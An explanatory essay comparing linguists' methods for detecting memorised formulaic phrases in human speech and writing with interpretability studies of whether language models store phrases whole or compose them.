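# Telling Memorised Formula from Novel Composition in Language Model Reasoning

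## What is formulaic language?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People test what it can do mostly by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball, which is five cents. A model gets the same score for a correct answer whether it repeated a solution that appeared many times in its training text, reused the solution to a similar puzzle with the new numbers put in, or worked the answer out using facts about prices and subtraction.

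The difference matters when someone uses the score to predict something else, such as how the model will do on an unpublished puzzle. Linguists have faced a similar problem with human speech for decades. Much fluent speech consists of ready-made phrases, which linguists call formulaic language, and a listener usually cannot tell which phrases the speaker has just composed and which were recalled whole. The linguists' concepts apply fairly well to models, with some adjustment.

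### Stored, or apparently stored

*The functions of formulaic language* (Wray and Perkins, 2000) gives a much-quoted definition of a formulaic sequence as a run of words or other meaningful elements, with or without gaps, that "is, or appears to be, prefabricated". Prefabricated here means that the speaker stores the sequence in memory and retrieves it whole instead of building it by the rules of grammar. Orlik (2017), who quotes the definition, gives the example of "cats", which a speaker could build from "cat" and the plural ending every time, though having it ready takes less effort. Storing a sequence as one unit, known as holistic storage, is compatible with knowing all its parts, and Schmitt, Sonbul and colleagues (2019), in *Formulaic Language and Collocation*, think it likely that adults normally store both the whole and its parts.

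The words "is, or appears to be" cover two different properties. Whether a sequence *is* prefabricated is a hidden fact about somebody's memory, but anyone can check a transcript for signs that it *appears* so. *Formulaic sequences with ideational functions in L1 student and expert academic writing* (Wang, 2021) lists two such signs, high frequency in a given situation and a fixed form. Sequences often have one without the other. "Lock, stock and barrel" is fixed but rare, while "at the end of" is common and perfectly regular. *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language* (Wray, 2012) uses this contrast to show that no single scale of "formulaicity" is adequate.

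Signs such as frequency also do not show whether a speaker stores a phrase whole. A speaker may use a phrase often because the occasion for it is common, yet assemble it from separate words each time. Psychologists have tested for whole storage with timing and recall experiments, but Schmitt and colleagues still suspect that it is more a metaphor than a mental reality, since very fast assembly of familiar words would give much the same results. Wray (2013), in *Formulaic language*, concedes that the field has no definition neutral between theories or methods.

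### Choosing phrases instead of words

In 1987 the linguist John Sinclair described two ways of putting a text together. Under the *open-choice principle*, a sentence is a row of slots, and at each slot "virtually any word can occur" (quoted in *lexical phrases syllabus and materials design*), as long as it fits the grammar and the sense. Under the *idiom principle*, the speaker draws on "semi-preconstructed phrases that constitute single choices", even where the phrase looks as if it could be taken apart. Someone who says "of course", for example, makes one choice, although it is written as two words. In Wray's account of Sinclair, the idiom principle comes first, meaning that people look for a meaning in the whole phrase and break it down only if they have to.

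The review *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* (2022) argues against treating the two principles as two separate systems in the mind, a store of phrases and a grammar, because there is no observable difference between what the two would produce. Either system could, in principle, produce every sentence that people say.

One reason to believe that speakers have a large stock of phrases is that an idea can usually be put into many grammatical sentences, of which native speakers would use only a few. In 1983, Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder asked how speakers know which ones to use, a puzzle they called *nativelike selection*. The review illustrates it with "my grandma's sick" and "the mother of my father is stricken by disease". Both are grammatical and mean roughly the same, but nobody says the second. Pawley and Syder's other puzzle was fluency, because people talk at a speed that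 leaves little time to plan each word. To explain both, they proposed that speakers know a great many sentence stems with most of the words already in place, and edit them to suit the occasion. Dwight Bolinger had similarly argued in 1976 that English speakers avoid "sometime else" because they have never heard it and so have no memory of it, not because a rule forbids it.

If that is right, anything that sounds like a native speaker has probably learned a great many stock phrases. We should therefore expect to find them in a model's fluent prose, and their presence alone is little evidence of whether the model can also reason.

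Erman and Warren (2000) estimated how much of a text is ready-made by analysing 19 extracts of between 100 and 800 words by hand. They treated each text as a series of slots in Sinclair's sense and classified the word in each slot as either an open choice or part of a prefabricated combination, or "prefab". Prefabs made up 58.6% of the spoken texts and 52.3% of the written ones. These percentages are approximate because the sample is small and the classification depends on the analysts' judgement of what is conventional.

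Other methods give other numbers. The review cites a study of film dialogue in which about a quarter of the expressions were idiomatic or formulaic. It also cites a statistical estimate based on *mutual information*, which compares how often two words stand together with how often they would do so by chance:

log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

If two words each make up one in a thousand words of a text, they would appear side by side by chance about once in a million pairs. If they actually appear together 64 times in a million, their mutual information is 6. By this kind of measure, between 20% and 50% of two-word sequences count as formulaic, depending on the collection of texts.

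These figures count different things and depend on what the search can find. Wang marked formulaic sequences by hand in nearly 100,000 words of student essays and research articles, using dictionaries and a phrase-finding program as aids. Of the 9,558 sequences that conveyed subject matter, the program found 32% in full and 30% in part, and missed 38%. It recognised "asked questions about" but missed "the question being asked". Anyone who measures copying by searching for identical strings will miss variants in the same way.

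### Formulas that make new verse

The study of oral poetry suggests that formulaic language can be creative. Milman Parry, a classicist at Harvard, had analysed the phrases that recur in the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. In the 1930s he recorded Yugoslav singers who performed long epics but could not read or write, to observe how such poems are composed. Parry defined a formula more narrowly than Wray and Perkins, as a group of words that a poet regularly uses, in the same metrical conditions, for one essential idea.

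Albert Lord, who carried on the work, explained the technique in the chapter *The Formula* of *The Singer of Tales* (1960). The Yugoslav line has ten syllables with a break after the fourth. A singer setting a scene in the town of Prilip can say *u Prilipu* in the first part of the line, *u Prilipu gradu* in the second, or fill the whole line with *U Prilipu gradu bijelome*, "in Prilip, that white city". Other towns fit the same places if their names have the right number of syllables. An apprentice learns some phrases from older singers, but Lord was convinced that someone who only collected and shuffled them would never become a singer. The apprentice has to absorb the patterns and learn to make new phrases from them at the speed of performance.

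Lord gives the example of Salih Ugljanin, an old singer from Novi Pazar, who needed to mention telegrams in a song about a recent war. He adapted a traditional line for ordering official letters, *Ti načini sitne bujruntije*, to *Ti načini sitne teligrafe*, "prepare short telegrams". The singular was harder to fit because *teligraf* has three syllables, while the existing formulas for messages suited words of two or four. Ugljanin's first attempt was a syllable too long, but later in the song he found a pattern that fitted.

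Lord also counted the formulas in fifteen lines from a song of Ugljanin's. He looked for their phrases in about 12,000 lines by the same singer, leaving out repeats from the same passage in other versions of the song. A quarter of the whole lines and half of the half-lines recurred exactly. All the others fitted some known pattern, and Lord expected that with more material, including other singers' songs, nearly all would prove to be exact formulas. The proportion of formula in these fifteen lines therefore ranges from a quarter to all, depending on what one counts and how much text one compares them with.

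Even so, Lord's *Introduction* to the book treats each performance as a separate song and rejects the idea that formulas are dead clichés. A singer either remembers a phrase or makes one by analogy with others, and Lord thought that "it may well be impossible to differentiate between the two", because a newly made phrase can be identical to an old one. This is limited evidence of creativity, since Lord added that the singers did not seek originality and used a ready-made phrase whenever they could think of one. The epics show that formulas can be a means of composition, though here within a tradition that changed slowly.

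Auctioneers and sports commentators also use the technique. Kuiper, who has studied both, treats their formulas and the epic singers' as parts of one subject. Children may go through something similar. Schmitt and colleagues give the example of a child who first learns "I wanna cookie" as a whole, and later gets from it a frame, "I wanna" plus any noun. Ellis (2012), in *Formulaic Language and Second Language Acquisition*, describes a general route of this kind, from fixed phrase to frame with slots to fully productive pattern, but admits that there was little direct evidence from long-term records of learners when he first proposed it.

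### From speakers to models

A phrase can be formulaic in a language without being so for a particular speaker, or formulaic for a speaker without being so in the language. Wray's example is "at the end of the war", which one experiment used as a non-formulaic phrase. For a participant who had acted in a school play of that title, it might have been a stored unit. Lord likewise held that a formula in a teacher's songs becomes a formula for the pupil only when the pupil uses it regularly.

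Applying this distinction to language models requires a few more terms. A model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that may be whole words or parts of words. Its *training corpus* is the text it learned from. Training on text prediction alone produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse some requests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

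*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training corpus. *Memorisation* is a model's retention of specific training text. Identifying it requires a stated test, such as whether the model can continue a passage word for word from its opening. Researchers use several such tests, which do not agree. A model can memorise answers from a contaminated corpus, but contamination alone does not prove that it did. *Compositional generalisation* means correctly handling a new combination of known parts, as when someone who knows "purple" and "giraffe" understands "purple giraffe" on first hearing it.

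### Four levels of reuse

Lord's two counts differ because reusing an exact line is different from reusing a pattern. The same distinction applies to a model's answers, so the claim that a model "just repeats its training data" means little until we know how much of the answer it reused. The bat-and-ball problem can illustrate the four possible *levels of reuse*.

The model can reproduce *exact text*, giving the five-cent answer with a published explanation word for word. A search for shared strings can detect this if the training corpus is available.

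Some formulaic text is *a frame with new words in its slots*. If the bat-and-ball problem is changed so that a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.20 together, and the racket costs two dollars more than the shuttlecock, the model writes the familiar explanation with "racket" for "bat" and the new prices. It correctly answers ten cents. Ugljanin's telegram is roughly the same kind of case. Few long strings match any source, but the order of the sentences and the steps of the solution come from existing explanations.

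*A familiar method.* Suppose two candidates share 1,100 votes and the winner gets 1,000 more than the loser. The wording and subject differ from those of the bat-and-ball puzzle, but the loser's votes can be found by the same method, by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, which gives 50. Most school mathematics applies familiar methods in this way, and teachers usually welcome it.

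A solver may have memorised the parts of a problem but not their combination. Suppose a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball, with all the numbers written in base eight. The remembered answer to the usual version, five cents, is now wrong. Subtracting 100 from 110 leaves 10, which means eight in base eight, and the ball costs half of that, four cents. A solver who knows the method and base eight, but has never seen them used together, has to combine them.

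Whether the last example belongs at that level depends on what the solver has seen before. A model that saw a page of base-eight shopping puzzles in training could reach the answer of four by a familiar method or by filling a frame, and its answer would look the same.

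## How is memorised language detected in people?

A transcript rarely shows whether a speaker recalled a phrase or composed it, so linguists rely on indirect signs of memorisation: how often people use the phrase, how fixed its form is, how they pronounce it, how quickly they process it, and whether they can still use it after brain damage. Each of these signs can also have other causes.

### Frequency and fixed form

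The easiest method is to search a large collection of texts for recurring word combinations. Conklin and Schmitt (2012), in *The Processing of Formulaic Language*, found only one experiment that directly tested whether phrases found this way are units in people's minds. In 2004, Schmitt, Grandage and Adolphs put recurrent phrases into a dictation and read it out in bursts of 20 to 24 words, which is more than short-term memory can hold. Listeners had to reconstruct each burst, and the researchers expected them to reproduce any phrase stored whole without pauses or changes. They did so for many phrases but not for many others, and the results varied from person to person, so a frequency search can only identify phrases that might be memorised.

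A fixed form is a somewhat better clue that a phrase is memorised. People say "safe and sound", never "sound and safe", whereas "television and radio" is fine in either order. Even so, speakers do not treat a fixed phrase as one long word. *Paths to formulaicity* (Cutler, 2021) describes experiments in which the idiom "hit the road" and the word "road" each made the other quicker to produce, so the idiom's separate words must still be active when someone uses it.

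Cutler also uses two criteria that Myles and Cordier proposed in 2017. A phrase counts as a unit for a speaker if the speaker says it fluently and there is evidence that it is a single unit, such as irregular grammar or a meaning that the words do not explain. Evidence that the speaker learned the phrase as a whole with a given meaning also satisfies the second criterion. Cutler had ten Japanese speakers of English memorise phrases such as "toyed with the idea of", half of them by imitating a recording and half by studying the words and structure. At the first test, they recalled 47 of the 60 phrases learned by imitation, but only 19 without a pause or correction. They recalled 52 of the 60 phrases they had studied, but only 11 fluently.

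The participants had deliberately learned all of these phrases about an hour earlier, but a test based on fluency would have missed most of them. The participants probably rebuilt some of the phrases they produced haltingly from remembered words. Those phrases would be memorised in the everyday sense but not stored whole.

### Pronunciation and speed

In casual speech "I don't know" often becomes something like "I dunno". Bybee and Scheibman (1999), in *The effect of usage on degrees of constituency*, studied how Americans pronounce "don't" in conversation. They found that speakers reduce the word most where it occurs most, after "I" and before certain verbs such as "know". "I don't go" keeps a fuller "don't". Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, point out that this difference would be hard to explain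 if speakers used the same stored word in both phrases. Bybee and Scheibman conclude that repetition binds words into a chunk, which speakers store separately and no longer need to analyse.

The reduction has at least two other explanations. It might reflect how often people find themselves not knowing something rather than how common the phrase is. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, raise this objection to much of the evidence from frequency. Speakers might also store only the single words but have strong links between them. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, notes that many frequency effects fit strong links just as well as stored wholes.

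Reading speed is also ambiguous evidence of memorisation. Conklin and Schmitt report that native speakers looked at "teeth" less often, and for less time, in "met the deadline by the skin of his teeth" than in "the dentist looked at his teeth". The readers may have retrieved the idiom whole or predicted its last word. To separate these explanations, researchers in one study asked people to complete openings such as "fish and ...". The predictability of the ending did not account for the faster reading of pairs in their usual order. But Conklin and Schmitt accept that predictability is built into formulaic phrases, so the two explanations are difficult to separate using reading times alone.

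A 2009 experiment by Kapatsinski and Radicke could distinguish predictability from whole storage because the two should affect response times in opposite directions. Listeners had to respond as soon as they heard "up", which occurred in verb phrases ranging from rare to very common. If only the predictability of "up" after the verb mattered, they should have become steadily faster as the phrases became more common. If common phrases are stored whole, a phrase like "come up" should compete with its own parts for recognition, making "up" harder to pick out.

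Listeners responded to "up" fastest in phrases of medium frequency and more slowly in rare phrases and the most frequent ones, so the reaction times formed a U-shaped curve. In an early summary in *Localist vs. distributed representation in psycholinguistics*, Kapatsinski interprets the initial speed-up as an effect of predictability and the later slowdown as the point where a larger unit emerges and begins to compete. Kapatsinski also warns against taking the exact shape of the curve literally, since the frequency groups were not evenly spaced.

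An earlier experiment by Sosa and MacFarlane found a similar effect with "of". Listeners detected it 37% of the time in very common combinations such as "kind of", compared with 60% in less common ones. But speakers often shorten "kind of" to "kinda", so listeners may have missed "of" because it wasn't fully pronounced. The pronunciation of "up" varies much less, which makes the later result more convincing. That result is still an average over many phrases and listeners, so it can't show that a particular person stores "come up" whole. It also doesn't show that the parts are missing from memory. Kapatsinski's later chapter suggests that listeners may recognise the phrase and move on before they notice "up".

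### Bread and butter

Morgan and Levy used word order to compare memory for particular phrases with general knowledge of the language. They chose pairs joined by "and", such as "bread and butter", because reversing them keeps the same words, meaning and grammar. Both orders describe the same situation, so how common that situation is cannot explain a difference between them.

English speakers have general preferences about the order of such pairs, such as putting the shorter word first. Some of these conflict. Putting the shorter word first gives "wife and husband", but speakers also tend to put the male term first. Morgan and Levy therefore combined the preferences in a statistical model to estimate how strongly a speaker with no memory of a pair should favour one order. They estimated people's direct experience from how often each order occurs in a large collection of texts. Participants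 then either chose between the two orders or read sentences containing them at their own pace.

The general preferences influenced how participants read pairs they had almost certainly never met, such as "bishops and seamstresses". For very frequent pairs, the order they had met before mattered most. Morgan and Levy propose that people rely more on direct experience, and less on the general preferences, the more often they have met an expression.

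Of the tests so far, this one comes closest to the question about models, because it separately estimates what memory and general knowledge would each produce. But it needs items for which the two would produce different orders. When general preferences also favour the familiar order, a person's choice does not show whether memory or general knowledge was responsible.

### What survives brain damage

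*Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with severe aphasia who can barely put a sentence together can often still count, swear or recite phrases they know by heart. *Formulaic Language and Language Disorders* (2012) reviews this evidence and finds a high proportion of formulaic expressions in all forms of aphasic speech. Damage to the right side of the brain, or to structures beneath the cortex, instead leaves speech with unusually few formulas. The review concludes that newly created language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, and formulaic language on a circuit that links the right hemisphere with the deeper structures.

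The most persuasive evidence is that the proportion of formulas falls after damage on the right. A rise after damage on the left would not be very persuasive alone, because the proportion rises automatically when a person loses the ability to make new sentences. Comprehension shows a similar split. In a 1987 experiment that Conklin and Schmitt describe, patients matched phrases they heard to pictures. Those with damage on the left did better than those with damage on the right on familiar phrases, but worse on new ones.

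A smaller study tested grammar directly in two Italian speakers whose grammar was impaired by aphasia. Italian adjectives must agree with their nouns, and the patients had trouble with this in new combinations such as *natura bella*, "beautiful nature". They did significantly better with the fixed expression *natura morta*, "still life", presumably because they could retrieve it with the agreement already in place.

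This is probably the best evidence that recalled and newly composed language can depend on different mechanisms even when the words look alike. It is less useful for classifying individual phrases, because the fact that someone can still say "good morning" after a stroke does not show whether a healthy speaker stores "at the end of".

### Memorised essays in an English exam

Examiners have to decide how to mark essays that may contain memorised language. In *The effect of memorized learning on the writing scores*, Wray and Pegg (2009) analysed 233 essays from IELTS, an international English test graded in bands up to 9. The essays were by Chinese speakers in bands 3 to 8 who had taken the test in Hong Kong, Taiwan, Malaysia, Australia, New Zealand or Fiji. The essay question was whether children from families without much money are better prepared for adult life than children of wealthy parents.

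Wray and Pegg could not know what each candidate had memorised. Instead they asked what would have been worth memorising for someone who did not know the question in advance. Their coders marked text copied from the question, errors, and words too hard to classify. They divided the remaining text, which read like a native speaker's, into three types:

- generic text that would fit almost any essay, such as "In summary, I strongly believe that";
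- phrases useful for a common topic, such as "the cost of living";
- text that would be useful only for this question, such as "train them to be more responsible".

The coders could not reliably tell the last two apart, so Wray and Pegg merged them. They justified this by arguing that anyone who has memorised enough phrases to cover every likely topic has in effect learned a good deal of English.

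This merged category rose steadily with the score, from an average of 51% of the text in band 3 to 75% in band 8, while errors fell. The amount of copied text had no reliable relation to the score. The amount of generic text had none either, except in Hong Kong, where better essays had more of it. Both weak and strong candidates use stock phrases to organise their essays, so counting these phrases is a poor guide to ability.

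The exam board also supplied an essay that had worried an examiner. Its first 88 words were almost all generic or copied, including the fluent "At first sight, this argument seems reasonable". The phrase "computer on the every where" appeared later. The number of errors suggested band 4, but only 5% of the essay fell into the merged category, compared with 55% of a typical band 4 essay.

Wray and Pegg suggest a shortcut for examiners checking a suspicious essay. The examiner highlights the native-like text that is neither copied nor generic, and compares its share of the essay with a minimum for the band, such as 26% for band 4, 40% for band 6 and 59% for band 8. An essay below the minimum deserves a closer look, but it may be fine. Three essays in the sample fell below the minimum, and none was nearly as odd as the problem essay. One, in band 7, relied rather heavily on prepared material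 but had few errors for an essay with so little original text. Wray and Pegg thought its grade was correct.

They insist that this procedure cannot prove memorisation, because both correct sentences and mistakes are ambiguous. A learner may first repeat a phrase perfectly without understanding it, then make errors while working out how it is built, and finally use it correctly with understanding. A learner who makes a mistake may therefore know more than one who doesn't. They also had no independent measure of the candidates' English, so they could not tell how many marks anyone gained from memorised text.

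Wray and Pegg advise markers to treat a memorised string as one item of vocabulary, so that candidates get credit for choosing and placing it but not for grammatical decisions they never made. For example, someone who writes "a certain je ne sais quoi" deserves credit for a well-chosen expression, but not for knowing French grammar. If a candidate has memorised a frame with gaps, the frame counts as one choice and the words in the gaps count separately.

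### Does the boundary matter?

A sceptic could say that all this depends on a line that nobody can draw. Examples include the coders' trouble with the two types of phrase and the difficulty of classifying verbs with particles. The meaning of "cut up" is clear from its parts, unlike that of "make up" in "make up a story", but *Distinguishing discrete and gradient category structure in language* (Brehm and Goldrick, 2017) cites evidence both for a continuous scale between such cases and for separate classes. Wray and Pegg's minimum shares also rest on a convention, a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations below the average for the band. A different multiple would have flagged different essays.

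The objection is right about totals such as Lord's, which depend on the rule for counting. But several of the findings do not need a boundary. Kapatsinski and Radicke compared reaction times across a range of frequencies, and Morgan and Levy measured how the influence of experience grows with exposure. Neither study had to decide at what point a phrase becomes a formula, because differences of degree can be measured without a sharp boundary.

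Anyone who has to make a decision, such as whether to send an essay for review or remove a question from a test, needs a cutoff. It makes sense to state the cutoff and check whether moving it slightly would change the decision.

### Which tests carry over to models

Frequency counts also work well for language models, and in one respect work better than they do for people. Researchers can search the training corpus of some models, whereas linguists use a general collection of texts as a rough substitute for what a person has heard and read. The word-order test is also easy to apply, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compare its probabilities for the two orders.

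Pronunciation has no counterpart in a model that handles only text. Reading time is not much more useful, since a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the phrase is familiar or new. The probability of the next word is a poor substitute because it measures predictability, which the human experiments were trying to rule out. Houghton and colleagues have adapted the experiment in which people press a button on hearing "up" by examining models' internal states instead. Researchers can also get something like the brain-damage evidence by disabling part of a model, and they can choose which part, which they cannot do with patients.

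Wray and Pegg's method transfers least well to language models. It assumes that memorising is hard work, so a candidate who does not know the question will prepare only phrases with many uses. A passage that fits only one question is therefore good evidence that a human candidate composed it. A language model could have copied such a passage, because it is trained on enormous amounts of text, useful or not, which may include the exam question with a sample answer. This is one reason why researchers alter the questions.

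## Do language models store phrases whole?

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, and revises the list in a series of steps called *layers*. These steps mix in information from the preceding words, so "up" has different numbers in "pick up" and "walked up". To find out what a representation contains, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the word from these numbers. If the probe does well on new examples, the information must be in the numbers, although the model may not use it.

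### Looking for "up" in "pick up"

Houghton and colleagues used probes to adapt the experiment in which people listening for "up" were slow to notice it in very common verb phrases. If a model also stores common phrases as units, "up" should be harder to recognise in its representations of them.

Houghton and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,000 sentences that used "up" as a preposition. Each probe learned to tell the "up" tokens from 1,000 other words in the same sentences, and every probe was more than 94% accurate on new sentences. The researchers then applied the probes to "up" after a verb, as in "pick up", which was not in the training data. Each probe gives each "up" a score, and a lower score means that it looks less like the ordinary preposition.

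They compared the scores with two properties of each phrase. *Frequency* is the logarithm of the number of times the phrase occurs. *Predictability* measures how strongly the verb leads one to expect "up", as the logarithm of the odds:

log [ count(verb + up) / ( count(verb) − count(verb + up) ) ]

Suppose two phrases, each a verb followed by "up", occur 200 times each. If the first verb occurs 1,000 times, the odds are 200 to 800 and the predictability is about −1.4. If the second verb occurs 100,000 times, its predictability is about −6.2. The first verb is therefore a much better clue that "up" is coming.

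Three of the models were small "BabyLMs", which Houghton and colleagues trained on 150 million tokens, less than half of what an average college-aged person has heard and read. The fourth was OLMo-3 7B, a larger model trained on web text. The table shows how much the score in the last layer changed when a phrase was one standard deviation more frequent, or more predictable, than average.

| Model | Preposition probe: frequency | Preposition probe: predictability | Letter probe: frequency | Letter probe: predictability |
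|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.09 |
| BabyLM 350M | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| OLMo-3 7B | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −2.00 |

The "letter probe" controls for meaning. "Up" in "give up" has little to do with direction, and common phrases may just use the word less literally. Houghton and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the same prepositions plus 1,000 different words that contain the letters, such as "cup" and "puppy". These probes had to recognise "up" whatever it meant, and they still gave lower scores to the more frequent phrases in all four models.

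Predictability had a less consistent effect. With the letter probe, it had no clear effect in the smallest model, a strong one in the next, and a small one in the opposite direction in the 1.3B model. The three BabyLMs, which were trained on the same text, show no upward trend with size. Houghton and colleagues suggest that predictability matters more in larger models, but only OLMo-3 stands out, and it differs from the others in training data as well as size.

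In OLMo-3, the average score on the preposition probe was 8.25, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the word is "up". A phrase one standard deviation above average on both frequency and predictability would score about 4.5, or 99%. So the model represents "up" in a common phrase less like the ordinary preposition, but the probe can still detect it easily. If the model does store these phrases whole, it also keeps their parts.

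Houghton and colleagues repeated the experiment with Whisper, a speech recogniser. Its decoder, which writes the transcript, showed both effects, even after the researchers controlled for how long the speaker took to say "up". Its encoder, which works from the sound alone, did not clearly show either. The models also differed from people in how they responded to phrase frequency. Listeners were slow with both the rarest and the most common phrases, while the models' scores were highest for rare phrases and fell as phrases became more common.

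### What the parts leave unexplained

A more direct approach is to predict a representation from its parts and measure what the prediction misses. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Everyone Was Right*, using single words in grammatical classes rather than phrases. For example, "walk" can be a noun or a verb, and they tested whether the model's representation of the verb "walk" is just "walk" plus "verb" or also contains something specific to that combination.

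They averaged each word's representations over the sentences in which it was a noun, and separately over those in which it was a verb. They then split each average into four parts:

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

M[i, c] is the average for item i (the word) in class c, and μ is the average over everything. The *item* part α(i) is what the word has in both classes, and the *class* part β(c) is what all the words share in that class. The *interaction* γ(i, c) is the remainder.

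Real representations in these models have between 768 and 2,048 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with one. Take these invented values:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| fish | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The average μ is 5. "Walk" averages 7, so its item part is +2, and nouns average 6, so their class part is +1. These add up to a prediction of 8 for "walk" as a noun, but the actual value is 9, so the interaction is +1. For "walk" as a verb, the prediction is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 and the actual value is 5, so the interaction is −1. The interactions for "fish" are −1 as a noun and +1 as a verb.

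To compare the sizes of the parts, we square each one and add up the squares over the four cells. The item parts come to 16, the class parts to 4 and the interactions to 4, so the interactions make up 4/24 of the total, or about 17%.

An average over a few dozen sentences also contains some chance variation, which would inflate the interaction. Houghton and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the sentences in half and counting only what the halves had in common.

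They applied the method to three BabyLMs and three Pythia models, which are similar in size but were trained on far more text. In the last layer, for 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, the item part was the largest, at 66% to 85%. The interaction was 10% to 25%, and the class part was 5% to 10%. For 49 nouns used as subjects and objects, the interaction was smaller, at 5% to 9%. It was almost absent in the early layers of each model and grew through the later ones.

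These shares leave out the effect of the particular sentence, which is much larger. Between 56% and 72% of the variation in a token's representation was specific to the context, and only 2% to 8% was interaction.

The interaction, however, also carries information about whether a word is being used as a noun or a verb. After removing the item and class parts, Houghton and colleagues trained a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. It was right 90% of the time in the largest BabyLM and 94% in the largest Pythia model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore have both a general distinction between nouns and verbs and a version of it specific to each word.

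The interaction is not necessarily a stored entry for "walk, verb". In the same paper, Houghton and colleagues invented artificial languages in which the effects of word and class added up, so there was nothing extra to learn about any combination. Small networks with a non-linear step still developed an interaction, detectable in 45% of runs when chance would give about 5%, so some interaction evidently comes from the way such networks compute. It was tiny, typically about 0.6% in the widest networks, and probably does not account for the 10% to 25% in the language models, although such simple networks are a poor guide to large ones. Another part of the interaction may reflect real differences in meaning, since going for a walk is not quite the same as walking the dog.

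### When the pieces disappear

The case for storage is stronger when the parts have no useful meaning. Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". No rule gives the word's meaning from these pieces, so the model has to learn that meaning for the whole sequence.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found possible evidence that language models store some phrases whole. They trained probes to identify a token, and the tokens just before it, from its representation. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a long word or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. They call this effect *token erasure* and suspect that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole.

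They turned this into a score for any sequence of tokens. The score is the fall in the probes' confidence in the correct tokens between layer 1 and layer 9, minus any fall for tokens outside the sequence. "Calgary", for example, consists of "Cal", "g" and "ary". The sequence "g", "ary" scores lower because confidence in "Cal" also falls, which suggests that the real unit is longer.

Feucht and colleagues used the score to search 500 Wikipedia articles for the model's *implicit vocabulary*, the sequences it treats as single items. They found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, 45% of which were multi-token names or words. For the newer Llama-3-8b they found about 900, of which only 5% were names or words of this kind. The method also missed over 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. Some of the other sequences look like formulas, such as "thank you for your understanding", but nobody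 has a list of the model's true units to check them against. Erasure is good evidence that models treat some sequences as wholes, but it is unreliable for telling whether a particular phrase is one of them.

### Two ways to copy

A probe cannot show what the model does with the information the probe finds. To learn that, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* with *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

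*Token induction heads* copy text one token at a time. If "waxwing" appeared earlier as "w", "ax", "wing", and the model has just written "w" again, these heads find the earlier "w" and make "ax", the token that followed it, more likely. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words instead. They took a single head's output from just before a repeated word and inserted it into a prompt without the repetition. If this made the *second* token of the word more likely, the head was probably carrying the entire word. They named such heads *concept induction heads* and found that these heads tend to attend to the end of the earlier word, where its full meaning is available.

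Disabling each kind of head had different effects in Llama-2-7b:

- Without the main token heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but could still translate words and give synonyms.
- Without the main concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy random tokens.
- Copying ordinary English words survived both.

With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a loop in a program as an equivalent one-line expression.

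The concept heads also seem to carry meanings that are independent of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

As in the evidence from brain damage, damage to one route spares the other. The separation was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b. The experiments concern copying from the prompt, so they do not show how a model recalls text from its training. They do show that a model that repeats an English sentence exactly may be either copying tokens or reconstructing the sentence from its meaning.

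### Word pairs and idioms

Researchers can also study word order in models, using pairs such as "men and women", as Morgan and Levy did with people. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages, or 600 word pairs. For each pair, they compared the share of the probability the model gave to each order with that order's share in large collections of web text.

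The models favoured the more common order in 73% to 79% of cases, averaged over the languages. The best results were for Chinese, at around 90%, and the worst for Arabic, at 62% to 69%. The models were less good at matching the strength of the preference, differing from the share in the web text by about 0.19 to 0.24 on average. For example, if people write one order 70% of the time and the model gives it 90%, the model favours the right order but is off by 0.2.

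A probe partly recovered the strength of the preference from the middle layers of one model, Qwen3-4B, with a rank correlation of up to 0.58. Yang and colleagues then pushed the model's representations along the direction the probe had found, which made the model less decided between the two orders. They take this as evidence that the model uses the information. But the preference for "men and women" weakened when they pushed one way, and the general pattern across pairs weakened when they pushed the other. If this direction controlled the strength of the preference, pushing one way should have increased it, so part of the effect may just be disruption to the model.

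The study also does not separate memory of a pair from general preferences such as putting the shorter word first. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Houghton, Sagae and Morgan, which found that English models mainly follow the word orders observed in text. That would mean the models rely on remembered pairs more than people do.

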